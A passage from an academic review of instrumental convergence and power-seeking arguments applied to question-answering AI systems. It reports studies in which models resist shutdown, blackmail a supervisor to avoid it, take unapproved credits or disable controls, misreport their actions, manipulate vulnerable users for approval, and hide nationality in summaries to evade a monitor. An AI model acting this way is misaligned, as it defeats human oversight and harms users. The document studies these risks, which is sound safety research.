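Thorstad's most important objection is that even if trained answerers did tend to keep sessions open, this would be far from a reason to expect a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue power. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: that many agents are likely to pursue some widely useful means, such as power, to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

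Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. In the usual argument, the claim that a system would resist shutdown is a reply to the objection that people could simply turn off a system that was trying to disempower them. This reply assumes that the system is already trying to disempower them. The formal notion of power doesn't show that it is, because it measures only how well an agent can achieve its own goals, and an agent could seek power in this sense in order to save the whales.

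The closing-reader example has the same gap. Sending "more" gives the answerer three further options, all of them ordinary repairs. To control anybody, an answerer would also need a goal that control serves, a reply that secures control, and readers who go along with that reply, none of which the theorems establish.

In another objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland, where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorems' logic most goals favour going there. One possible response is to accept this, but then the danger could easily be solved by telling AI systems about Dreamland. The other is that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland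 states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second response but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If a large network of states can count for no more than one, then we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

The logged version of the closing-reader example resembles Dreamland on a small scale, because each extra unread ending with its own reward makes "bye" more likely to be average-optimal. If the answerer could save any one of 27 notes to a disk that nobody reads, "bye" would be average-optimal with probability 9/10. It's hard to believe that a bigger disk would make a real answerer more willing to end a session. This supports Thorstad's suspicion that counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. But the same suspicion applies to Turner's argument that an answerer has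 no general tendency to seek power, because that argument also counts unread text.

### What a request to stop tells the system

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, the agent prevents the press if it prefers what would happen if it stayed on, and presses the button itself if it prefers what would happen if it were shut down. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop, and illustrates the point with a pet dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the pavement, but drops it when told to.

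A request to stop is also evidence that the advice is harmful. Suppose that an answerer's advice is harmful in 1% of conversations, and that customers ask it to stop in 90% of the harmful conversations and 10% of the harmless ones. A request then raises the probability of harm from 1% to about 8%. If continuing is worth 1 when the advice is harmless and −20 when it is harmful, the expected value of continuing is 0.79 before the request and −0.75 after it. An answerer with these values therefore stops when asked, although it had good reason to continue before the request. The request arrives as text, so the answerer needs no extra sensor or button to take it into account.

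This argument works only if the answerer cares about harm to the customer. An answerer that didn't care would learn from the request only that its session may be about to end. Thorstad accepts that the argument doesn't apply to indifferent or badly confused agents, but he asks those who predict catastrophe to defend the assumption that we will build such agents. Neither Thornley's theorem nor the power-seeking theorems support that assumption.

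Overestimating resistance to shutdown can also do harm. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents in small grid worlds to be neutral about how long they operate. Such an agent makes each possible length of operation equally likely and does as well as it can within each. Thorstad objects that longer operation is often more useful. A neutral help-desk system would end the conversation after giving instructions half the time. If the instructions alone fixed 40% of connections and a longer conversation fixed 70%, neutrality would lower the success rate from 70% to 55%.

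### Random desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) examines instrumental convergence without assuming a Markov decision process or a reward function. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing, and assigns each possible world a random number for how well it satisfies those desires. The numbers are independent, have the same expected value, and are distributed symmetrically around it. Each world includes the act Sia chose, so Sia can care about the act itself as well as its results.

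If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one, whatever the acts are. With n acts, Sia chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so at least 25% for three acts. But Gallow finds three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, provided the random numbers follow the same normal distribution. In many decisions, Sia is also more likely to preserve its desires than to change them, and in sequences of choices it tends towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

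The first bias arises because the best of several options usually has an extreme expected value, and an uncertain act seldom does, since its expected value is an average over several possible worlds. Suppose an answer-only system can give three replies. Two have certain results, and the third has two equally likely results because the reader is hard to predict. If desires are normally distributed, the third reply is best about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35%. Gallow doesn't discuss answer-only systems, but the bias should matter for them, since all their effects depend on what people do with their text.

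For an answerer, the bias against chance can conflict with the bias towards later choices. In the closing-reader example, "more" allows more choices later and is still best 75% of the time under Gallow's assumptions. If each of the three further answers has two equally likely results, while "bye" reliably ends the session, the probability that "more" is best falls to about 70%. An unpredictable reader thus slightly weakens the tendency to keep the conversation going in this example. The bias towards later choices disappears if the answerer can write equally many strings after either reply and every string counts, as in Turner's tree.

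A bias towards later choices can also lead an agent to risk its survival. In Gallow's example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Random desires make Sia more likely to play, because most of its possible plans begin with playing. A help-desk system would face a similar choice if an intrusive question made one customer in six leave at once but allowed many more turns with the rest. An answerer with random desires would tend to prefer that question to a safe reply that left it no further choices.

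Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

### Where power cannot rank the options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. Tarsney models an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximizes the expected utility of the final outcome. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there. More power means a wider set of lotteries, and Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways.

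| One position gives more power than another if its set of lotteries | What follows for an agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| contains every lottery of the other, and more | it is strictly more likely to choose that position |
| extends beyond the other's in every direction | it is practically certain to choose it |
| contains a relabelled copy of the other's, and more | it is at least as likely to choose it |
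| extends in every direction beyond a relabelled copy | it is strictly more likely to choose it |

These results hold for any distribution of goals that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no assignment of utilities and gives zero probability to complete indifference. In the original closing-reader example, only the third definition applies, with c relabelled as one of the three repairs. If the answerer can also close the session after "more", the first definition applies too, because every result of "bye" is also available after "more". The answerer then sends "more" with probability 7/8 if utilities are independent and uniform and a coin toss settles ties.

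The second definition describes an all-purpose resource, one that makes an agent better at whatever it wants to do. An agent that can get such a resource will accept some risk of a bad outcome to do so, if the risk is small enough. Tarsney's examples are money, energy and computing power, none of which an answerer can spend. The closest equivalent is probably its readers' trust, because readers who trust it are more likely to act on anything it recommends. If so, Tarsney's result suggests that an answerer with long-term goals about the world would have a reason to build trust, by being or seeming reliable.

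Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose an answerer can open a conversation in two ways, the conversation has four possible results, and the customer follows advice only some of the time. After the first opening, the answerer can rule out any one result by warning the customer against it, and the other three are then equally likely. After the second, it can recommend any one result, which then happens with probability 1/2, while the other three have probability 1/6 each. An answerer that is happy with every result but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first opening and 5/6 from the second. An answerer that wants exactly one result gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which opening gives more power therefore depends on which goals answerers tend to have, and someone who knows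 nothing about those goals cannot predict the choice.

The problem largely disappears when one option gives the agent near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would do better to take that option, unless it already expects to do very well or would have to give up a great deal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about agents in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky. An ordinary system that answers help-desk questions is clearly in the second position. A question-answering system would be much closer to the first if its readers did almost anything it said and included people in control of governments or armies.

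A person can have absolute power without taking any from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. A customer who follows all of the answerer's suggestions gives it the same kind of power over the router, but can still ignore them. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves a formal treatment of that case to later work.

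### Tests of systems with tools

These arguments leave much to be settled by evidence about what trained systems do. Most of the relevant tests involve systems that can act directly on a computer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

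Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the shutdown and that the remaining problem was mostly with one model. All the models could run commands, so they could tamper with the shutdown script themselves, whereas a system that can only give answers would have had to persuade someone else to do it.

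A test of Anthropic's Claude 4, which Thorstad also describes, comes closer to that. The model had access to fictional emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail works only if the reader gives in, so in principle a system that can only give answers could attempt it too, although without access to email it would have fewer secrets to use and less ability to carry out its threat.

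The most systematic test so far also used agents with tools. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten language models seven office-style tasks on a command line. In one, a cloud service is about to run short of credits. The official solution is to scale services down and request an extension, but the agent can also take credits from another team without the required approval. In others, the shortcut is to disable the controls that would end a training run or shut down the agent's virtual machine. The tasks were meant to resemble ordinary work, and the instructions never suggested the shortcuts. Each model attempted eight versions of each task, three times per version, for 1,680 runs in total.

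The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models took it in 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The eight versions made it possible to compare causes.

| Change to the task | Effect on the rate of shortcuts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official route blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rules about the shortcut made vague | +4.8 |
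| Success described as critical | 0.0 |
| Existential stakes added to critical ones | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |

Blocking the official route increased the number of runs with shortcuts from 4 to 37 out of 210. Making a permitted shortcut useless reduced the number of shortcuts, which suggests that the agents took them partly because they were useful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts aimed at completing the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. These results fit instrumental reasoning about an assigned task better than a general desire for power. Some of the shortcuts they counted, such as leaving hidden notes for later sessions, are also only loosely related to the means on Bostrom's list.

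An answer-only system could not have taken any of these shortcuts itself. It could only have advised a person to move the credits or disable the controls, and that person could have refused. But some agents misreported what they had done, and an answer-only system can give false reports just as easily. One Gemini model described an unauthorized transfer as "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such misreports do not establish deliberate deception.

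### Training on the approval of readers

Williams and Carroll (2024) ran the experiment closest to an answerer's situation, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up, in settings modelled on practical use. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A model can manipulate a user into approving of it without any tools, as long as the user reads its text and responds.

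Training on user feedback can favour manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and give manipulative answers a thumbs up every time, while other users do so only 20% of the time. All users give honest answers a thumbs up 70% of the time. A system would then get a thumbs up in 21.6% of conversations if it manipulated everyone, 70% if it was always honest, and 70.6% if it manipulated only the vulnerable users. The average gain over honesty is small because it comes entirely from vulnerable users, whose approval rate rises by 30 percentage points. An evaluator who sampled conversations at random would see manipulation in only one in fifty.

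This result weakens the suggestion that the question is moot for trained systems. The models were not optimal policies, and nobody had shuffled their rewards, yet they learned to influence the people who read their output. The result also supports Ofer's claim that a reward that depends on readers can give a model an incentive to manipulate them. But the manipulation came from one particular reward, approval, and Williams and Carroll present their work as a warning about feedback that a model can game. Their experiment didn't test whether most other rewards would have had the same effect, and the power-seeking theorems are claims of that kind. A thumbs up also doesn't give a model more options or protect it from shutdown, so these models learned to manipulate people without seeking power in Turner's sense.

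## How far ahead the agent plans

An answerer can be farsighted in two ways. It can care about rewards that arrive long after it writes its answer, and it can have more answers still to choose. In the closing-reader example, an answerer tends to keep the session open only if it is farsighted in both ways. One that cares about the distant future but never gets to write again has no such tendency.

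### The closing-reader example at every discount rate

The result that "more" is optimal with probability 3/4 holds for an answerer that maximizes its long-run average reward. With discounting, the open session also matters, because the answerer spends one time step there and collects its reward, R(m). Leaving out the starting state, which counts equally either way, "bye" is worth γR(c)/(1 − γ). "More" is worth γR(m) + γ²M/(1 − γ), where M is the highest of the rewards at w1, w2 and w3. Multiplying both by (1 − γ)/γ shows that "more" is better when

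R(c) < (1 − γ)R(m) + γM

Suppose again that rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers in that range, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The probability that a uniform R(c) falls below it therefore equals its expected value. R(m) averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4, so "more" is optimal with probability (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which simplifies to 1/2 + γ/4. This probability is 0.5 at γ = 0, 0.625 at γ = 0.5 and 0.75 at γ = 1.

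When the discount rate γ is 0, the answerer compares only the immediate rewards of the closed and open sessions, and each is equally likely to be higher. Turner and colleagues make the same point about greedy agents in their own example. The POWER of the two sessions doesn't change with the discount rate, so "more" seeks more POWER even for an answerer that hardly values the future, though such an answerer has little reason to want the options.

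A longer wait also weakens the tendency. If the session stays open for d time steps before the customer tries a repair, and the answerer has no other choices to make while it waits, the probability becomes 1/2 + γᵈ/4. With γ = 0.9, the probability falls from 0.725 for a wait of one step to about 0.59 for a wait of ten.

No theorem supplies the value at γ = 0.5, since Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to the original example and Theorem 6.13 covers only average reward. A theorem about most reward functions couldn't supply it either, because at γ = 0.5 "bye" is optimal more often than "more" in some orbits. Take a reward function with the six values 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999, where each value falls short of 1 by ten times as much as the next. "More" is then optimal only if c has a lower reward than both m and the best of the three repairs. If m has a lower reward than c, the single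 step spent in m loses more reward than any repair can make up. "More" is optimal for 324 of the 720 members of this orbit and "bye" for 396. Rewards with more extreme spacing give the same count at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

The figure of 0.625 therefore applies to uniform rewards, not to most reward functions in the theorems' sense. Adding the time step in which the customer reads the instructions makes Proposition 6.9 apply and removes every majority for "bye". With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, the probability that "more" is optimal then rises to 0.675.

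### An agent that answers once

Now suppose the answerer writes only its first reply. If it sends "more", the customer looks at the router's lights and picks one of the three repairs, each with probability 1/3. The possible outcomes are the same as before, but the answerer no longer chooses among them.

After its only answer, an agent has no more choices to make, though chance may still affect what happens. Its POWER is therefore a weighted average of the expected rewards of later states, with weights that add up to 1. If every state has an expected reward of 1/2, every answer leads to a POWER of 1/2, regardless of how readers respond or how much the agent values the future. This holds even if the rewards aren't independent.

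The choice of first reply also becomes even. The condition for "more" now uses the average of the three repairs' rewards, which has an expected value of 1/2, instead of the highest reward, which has an expected value of 3/4.

| Discount rate | Probability that "more" is optimal if the answerer chooses the repair | Probability if the customer chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
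| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

These figures again depend on uniform rewards. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit favours "more" by three to one for an average-optimal answerer, since any of the three repairs may be the rewarded one. If one state has a reward of 0 and the rest have 1, the orbit favours "bye" by three to one, because "more" risks the one bad repair. So neither reply is optimal for most reward functions.

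This case is close to the bandit model, in which developers score a whole response as one action. A system that really faced such a problem would gain nothing by keeping its options open, because it would never get to use them.

Its answers can still do harm. Suppose the customer is an engineer at the internet provider, who asks for a command and applies the answer to a million routers. A bad command could cut off a million homes. The answerer's POWER afterwards is still 1/2, the same as if it had replied with a greeting, because POWER measures what the agent can still choose, not what it has already caused. Likewise, in Ofer's sales example, the answerer gains no POWER from the string that starts a process to take over most of the internet's computers, provided everything the process does follows automatically from the string. If the process instead runs a copy of the answerer that keeps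 making decisions, a modeller would have good reason to count those decisions as the same agent's, and it would then not be a single-answer agent.

### An agent whose rewards end at the door

Most useful conversations need more than one answer. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) therefore designed an agent that can plan over several answers but stops receiving rewards before its answers can affect the outside world. They call it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and present it as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis.

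BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer completes the episode by giving BoMAI a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens. The next episode begins when an operator returns and starts it. A time limit keeps any episode from lasting forever.

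The informal argument for safety is that BoMAI maximizes only the reward of the current episode, and changing the outside world cannot increase that reward. Its answers cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has already given all of the episode's rewards. In a causal influence diagram, no chain of arrows leads from BoMAI's answers through the outside world to those rewards. A counterfactual oracle breaks the same chain by hiding the rewarded answers from readers, whereas BoMAI's operator reads every answer.

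This is consistent with the power-seeking theorems, which count reward functions over all of a model's states. Nothing that BoMAI's current answers cause outside the room can affect its rewards, so the design excludes the goals for which outside power would be useful.

Inside the room, however, the design gives BoMAI a reason to keep the conversation going. Suppose the help-desk customer sits in such a room and rates each reply from 0 to 1. "Bye" earns one rating, after which the customer leaves and the remaining rewards are 0. "More" earns one rating for the question and another for the best of three further answers. If all the ratings are independent and uniform, "more" is optimal with probability 19/20. A horizon that ends when the customer leaves can thus strengthen the tendency to keep a session open, although it removes any interest in what happens afterwards. Cohen and colleagues accept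 a limited version of this, saying that any power BoMAI would seek is confined to the box.

### What the agent believes about its rewards

The informal argument describes how BoMAI's rewards really work, but BoMAI has to learn this from experience and could learn something else. Its computer stores the rewards in memory. A capable agent might consider whether it could trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would alter the stored numbers and raise the reward for an episode that is already over. BoMAI's world-model could treat the reward as what the operator gives or as whatever the computer's memory ends up containing. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit all the evidence equally well. An agent that adopted the second would have a reason to influence the outside world.

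Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it describes for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. To steer BoMAI towards benign models, they give it a prior that penalizes memory use. Each world-model is a program that can use only a limited amount of memory during an episode but unlimited memory between episodes. A benign model can leave the outside world unchanged during an episode and update it afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards presumably has to keep track of those events during the episode, which takes more memory.

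Each extra bit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by a factor β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, a model that uses five more bits than another starts with a weight 100,000 times smaller, other things being equal. According to the theorem, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI plans only with benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1.

The proof combines two results with an assumption. The model BoMAI chooses eventually predicts very accurately what happens under BoMAI's own behaviour. With a small enough β, that model also very probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the perfectly accurate one, so a non-benign model very probably cannot remain BoMAI's choice.

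The argument depends most on this last assumption, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) call the Space Requirements Assumption. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, they looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks. For each task they found the smallest neural network among agents that performed above the median, and compared its width with the number of variables that describe the task. Widths ranged from 8 for a pendulum with three variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. They call this evidence preliminary. An easier version of the same walking task also has 24 variables but needed a width of only 400, so the widths reflect difficulty as well as the number of variables. They also suggest a closer test, which would add an outside world to a task and check whether agents need more memory.

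The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers. The second assumption requires a class of models so large that no real computer could run the agent. BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, but less often over time. A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

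These results do not establish how many episodes BoMAI needs before it is safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally. They expect BoMAI to learn very quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, which the mentor can demonstrate directly. Learning enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there would probably take much longer, because BoMAI never sees it. This argument seems plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but it is less reassuring for a language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about the outside world before its first conversation.

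Even with a perfectly benign model, BoMAI is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this deception a fault that people could find and fix over time, since the agent would have no further plans that depend on it. They are more concerned about blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. They answer that BoMAI can reach the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This works against an open threat, but an operator could still carry out a harmful plan without recognizing it, although BoMAI would have no particular reason to prefer such a plan.

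### Incentives that cross episodes

BoMAI has a short horizon by definition, but developers of trained systems have to produce one through training. That training can select for effects that the reward function ignores. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early demonstration of this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learning algorithm wouldn't lead the learner to adopt it. Changing the algorithm can reveal the incentive even if the rewards stay the same.

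The test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. The agent's reward at each step depends on its current action and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward at the current step. But cooperating adds 1 to the reward at the next step, so an optimal agent cooperates if γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so a properly shortsighted learner should defect. Learners that used a simple algorithm defected almost every time.

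The result changed with the addition of population-based training, a method that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that has been cooperating tends to score higher because it benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so the method copies it. Populations trained this way often learned to cooperate, especially when they were large and replacement was frequent. Each learner still had γ = 0, so the longer horizon came from the selection among learners.

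Selection wasn't the only cause, because Q-learning also failed in three of five runs with γ = 0, and cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in those runs. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. A learner usually repeats its last action, so it mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, when the reward is 0, and mostly defects just after it has defected, when the reward is −1/2. Cooperation can then look as good as defection, although it earns less reward whichever action came before.

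Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits a different learner. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to near the level seen without population-based training, though small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in a simulation of news recommendation. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests and the mix of people using the service also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

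These learners were so small that a single number determined an agent's whole behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. The experiments show that a discount rate of 0 doesn't guarantee shortsighted behaviour, but they don't show how often the problem arises in language models. A help-desk firm could accidentally recreate the conditions if it trained each version of its answerer on ratings of single replies, but kept whichever version brought the most customers back the following week. Replies that only half fix a fault might then spread, even though no reply was rated on whether the customer came back.

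### Training language models with a shorter horizon

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a short horizon on language models and small simulated agents. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), reinforces each step only according to that step's own reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be. Ordinary reinforcement learning also reinforces an early step if it leads to high rewards later. To isolate the effect of the horizon, the researchers gave both methods the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps.

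Farquhar and colleagues had a Gemini 1.5 Flash model write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The model earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it had not seen. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code was better. They repeated the experiment ten times with each method.

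In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on the loan. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions became more accurate than they could have been without nationality, and the monitor rarely detected anything. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the same change had little effect on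 it.

The loan experiment is the most directly relevant to answer-only agents, because the model worked entirely through text. Its first message influenced a later reader, in this case the model itself. With the longer horizon, the model learned to write messages whose real purpose the monitor couldn't detect.

In the third experiment, the researchers varied the horizon step by step. An agent in a small grid world was meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would detect the box and end the episode. The agent could instead block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward. Agents with a short horizon did the intended task, while agents with a longer one learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's guidance less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, so a developer may not be able to use the shortest horizon.

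Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network version of this task. In 91.5% of episodes, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice, and in 7.7% it behaved as intended. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the exact guidance with guidance that a program had learned from examples. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. These runs also used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they don't show whether a short horizon still helps when the guidance is imperfect.

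The planning horizon can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose customers in a two-turn help-desk conversation rate a plain first question at 0.8 and the reply that follows it at 0.6. They rate a flattering first question at 0.7, but it improves their mood, so they rate the next reply at 0.9. Training on the total favours flattery, by 1.6 to 1.4, while training on each turn separately favours the plain question, by 0.8 to 0.7. If customers rated the flattering question at 0.85, however, both methods would teach flattery.

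Farquhar and colleagues describe the same limit with a theorem about causal influence diagrams. An agent with ordinary training has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state and rewards of its current step. Those rewards include the overseer's approval, so the MONA agent still has a reason to make people think well of its current answer. A short horizon therefore does not protect against manipulation that works within a single message.

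They also don't claim that shorter horizons always prevent multi-step plans. A shortsighted agent can take the first step of a harmful plan by accident, if that step brings an immediate reward, and then be in a position to complete the rest. Their appendix includes a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Because more foresight can lower the total, no simple rule connects the length of the horizon to what the agent achieves. They still expect accidental discoveries to be much less dangerous than deliberate optimization over many steps.

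None of these experiments measured whether models avoid shutdown or keep conversations open. In the closing-reader example, optimizing one turn at a time corresponds to γ = 0, where uniform rewards give no tendency either way. If an overseer also rewards the first reply for its expected usefulness, the answerer will ask about the lights whenever the overseer thinks asking will help. It then prefers the longer conversation because of the overseer's judgement rather than a search for options.

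A model can also plan further ahead than it was rewarded for during training. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that next-token prediction seems to imply a shortsighted model, yet language models write long, coherent texts and solve problems that take many steps. Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning adds. If a model has acquired a stable character with aims of its own, it may pursue them over several turns without having been rewarded for it. For example, a question-answering model that learned from human conversations how salespeople keep a customer talking could still do the same after its developers had rated every reply separately.

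## Whether human readers give the environment the required symmetry

The power-seeking theorems apply to a farsighted answerer only if the futures it can reach through one option include a relabelled copy of the futures it can reach through another. This symmetry depends on how people react to what it writes, because an answerer affects the world only through them.

### A reader who leaves for good

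The symmetry is easiest to find when a reader can permanently end the answerer's influence. In the original closing-reader example, the closed session, c, can swap places with any of the three repairs. Turner has said that the research focused on survival partly because death automatically meets the disjointness condition. A dead agent can't act, so its future doesn't overlap with any future of a surviving agent.

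Corollary 6.14 requires even less, because it needs only one other state where the agent can be certain to end up and stay. Suppose every customer who is told to call the provider does so. Then, even if the answerer's other advice has unpredictable results, in every orbit at least as many reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than c as favour c.

However, the session must stay closed. If the customer always comes back a week later with the same fault, c isn't an end state, and an average-optimal answerer can send "bye" first without lowering its average reward.

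Turner and colleagues expect Theorem 6.13 to apply to many standard environments because those environments are regular. For example, a robot that can move freely between three similar rooms has a similar set of long-run outcomes for each room. A reader's reactions to two different pieces of advice are not regular in this way.

### When readers are unpredictable

Turner later restated the theorems in a general form that doesn't need a Markov decision process. The agent chooses from a finite set of lotteries over outcomes and maximizes expected utility. If each option guarantees a single outcome, a copy is easy to find, because any outcome can swap places with any other. If the options involve chance, the copy must also match the probabilities. A commenter asked Turner about a case in which every lottery on one side had three equally likely outcomes and every lottery on the other had two.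 Turner agreed that the theorems don't cover all such cases, and added that they would otherwise prove far too much.

Ofer raised the same problem about Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game moves with certainty to one end state. But if another ghost moves at random, and the end state records where the ghosts are, a surviving player can't be certain of reaching any particular end state. So the surviving player's futures contain no copy of the immediate "game over". Ofer noted that the paper's example works only because the real game's ghosts apparently move predictably whenever they can kill. Human readers are less predictable than those ghosts, so they raise the same problem as the randomly moving one.

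Chance can break the symmetry, as in this invented variant of the closing-reader example. "Bye" still leads with certainty to c, but the answerer has only two further answers after "more", and half of all customers are hasty. If it recommends a restart, a patient customer restarts the router (r1) and a hasty one wipes its settings (r2). If it recommends a new cable, a patient customer fits one (k1) and a hasty one unplugs the wrong cable (k2). The answerer can't tell which kind of customer it has, so each recommendation leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. No relabelling can turn a certain outcome into two equally likely ones, so the theorems don't apply.

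The answerer still tends to keep the session open if rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. "More" is optimal if the better of the two answers has a higher expected reward than c. Since c's reward is uniform, the probability of this equals the mean of the better answer's expected reward. Each answer's expected reward is the average of two uniform numbers, and the larger of two such averages has a mean of 37/60, or about 0.62. If each answer always led to a single outcome, the probability would be 2/3.

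A claim about most reward functions, though, has to hold in every orbit. For example, there are 120 ways to assign the reward values 1, 0.98, 0.9, 0.01 and 0 to the five outcomes, 24 for each possible reward at c.

| Reward at c | Expected reward of the better answer after "more" | "Bye" wins | "More" wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 0.94 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.98 | at most 0.95 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 if the rewards 1 and 0.98 belong to the same answer, otherwise at most 0.505 | 16 | 8 |
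| 0.01 | at least 0.94 | 0 | 24 |
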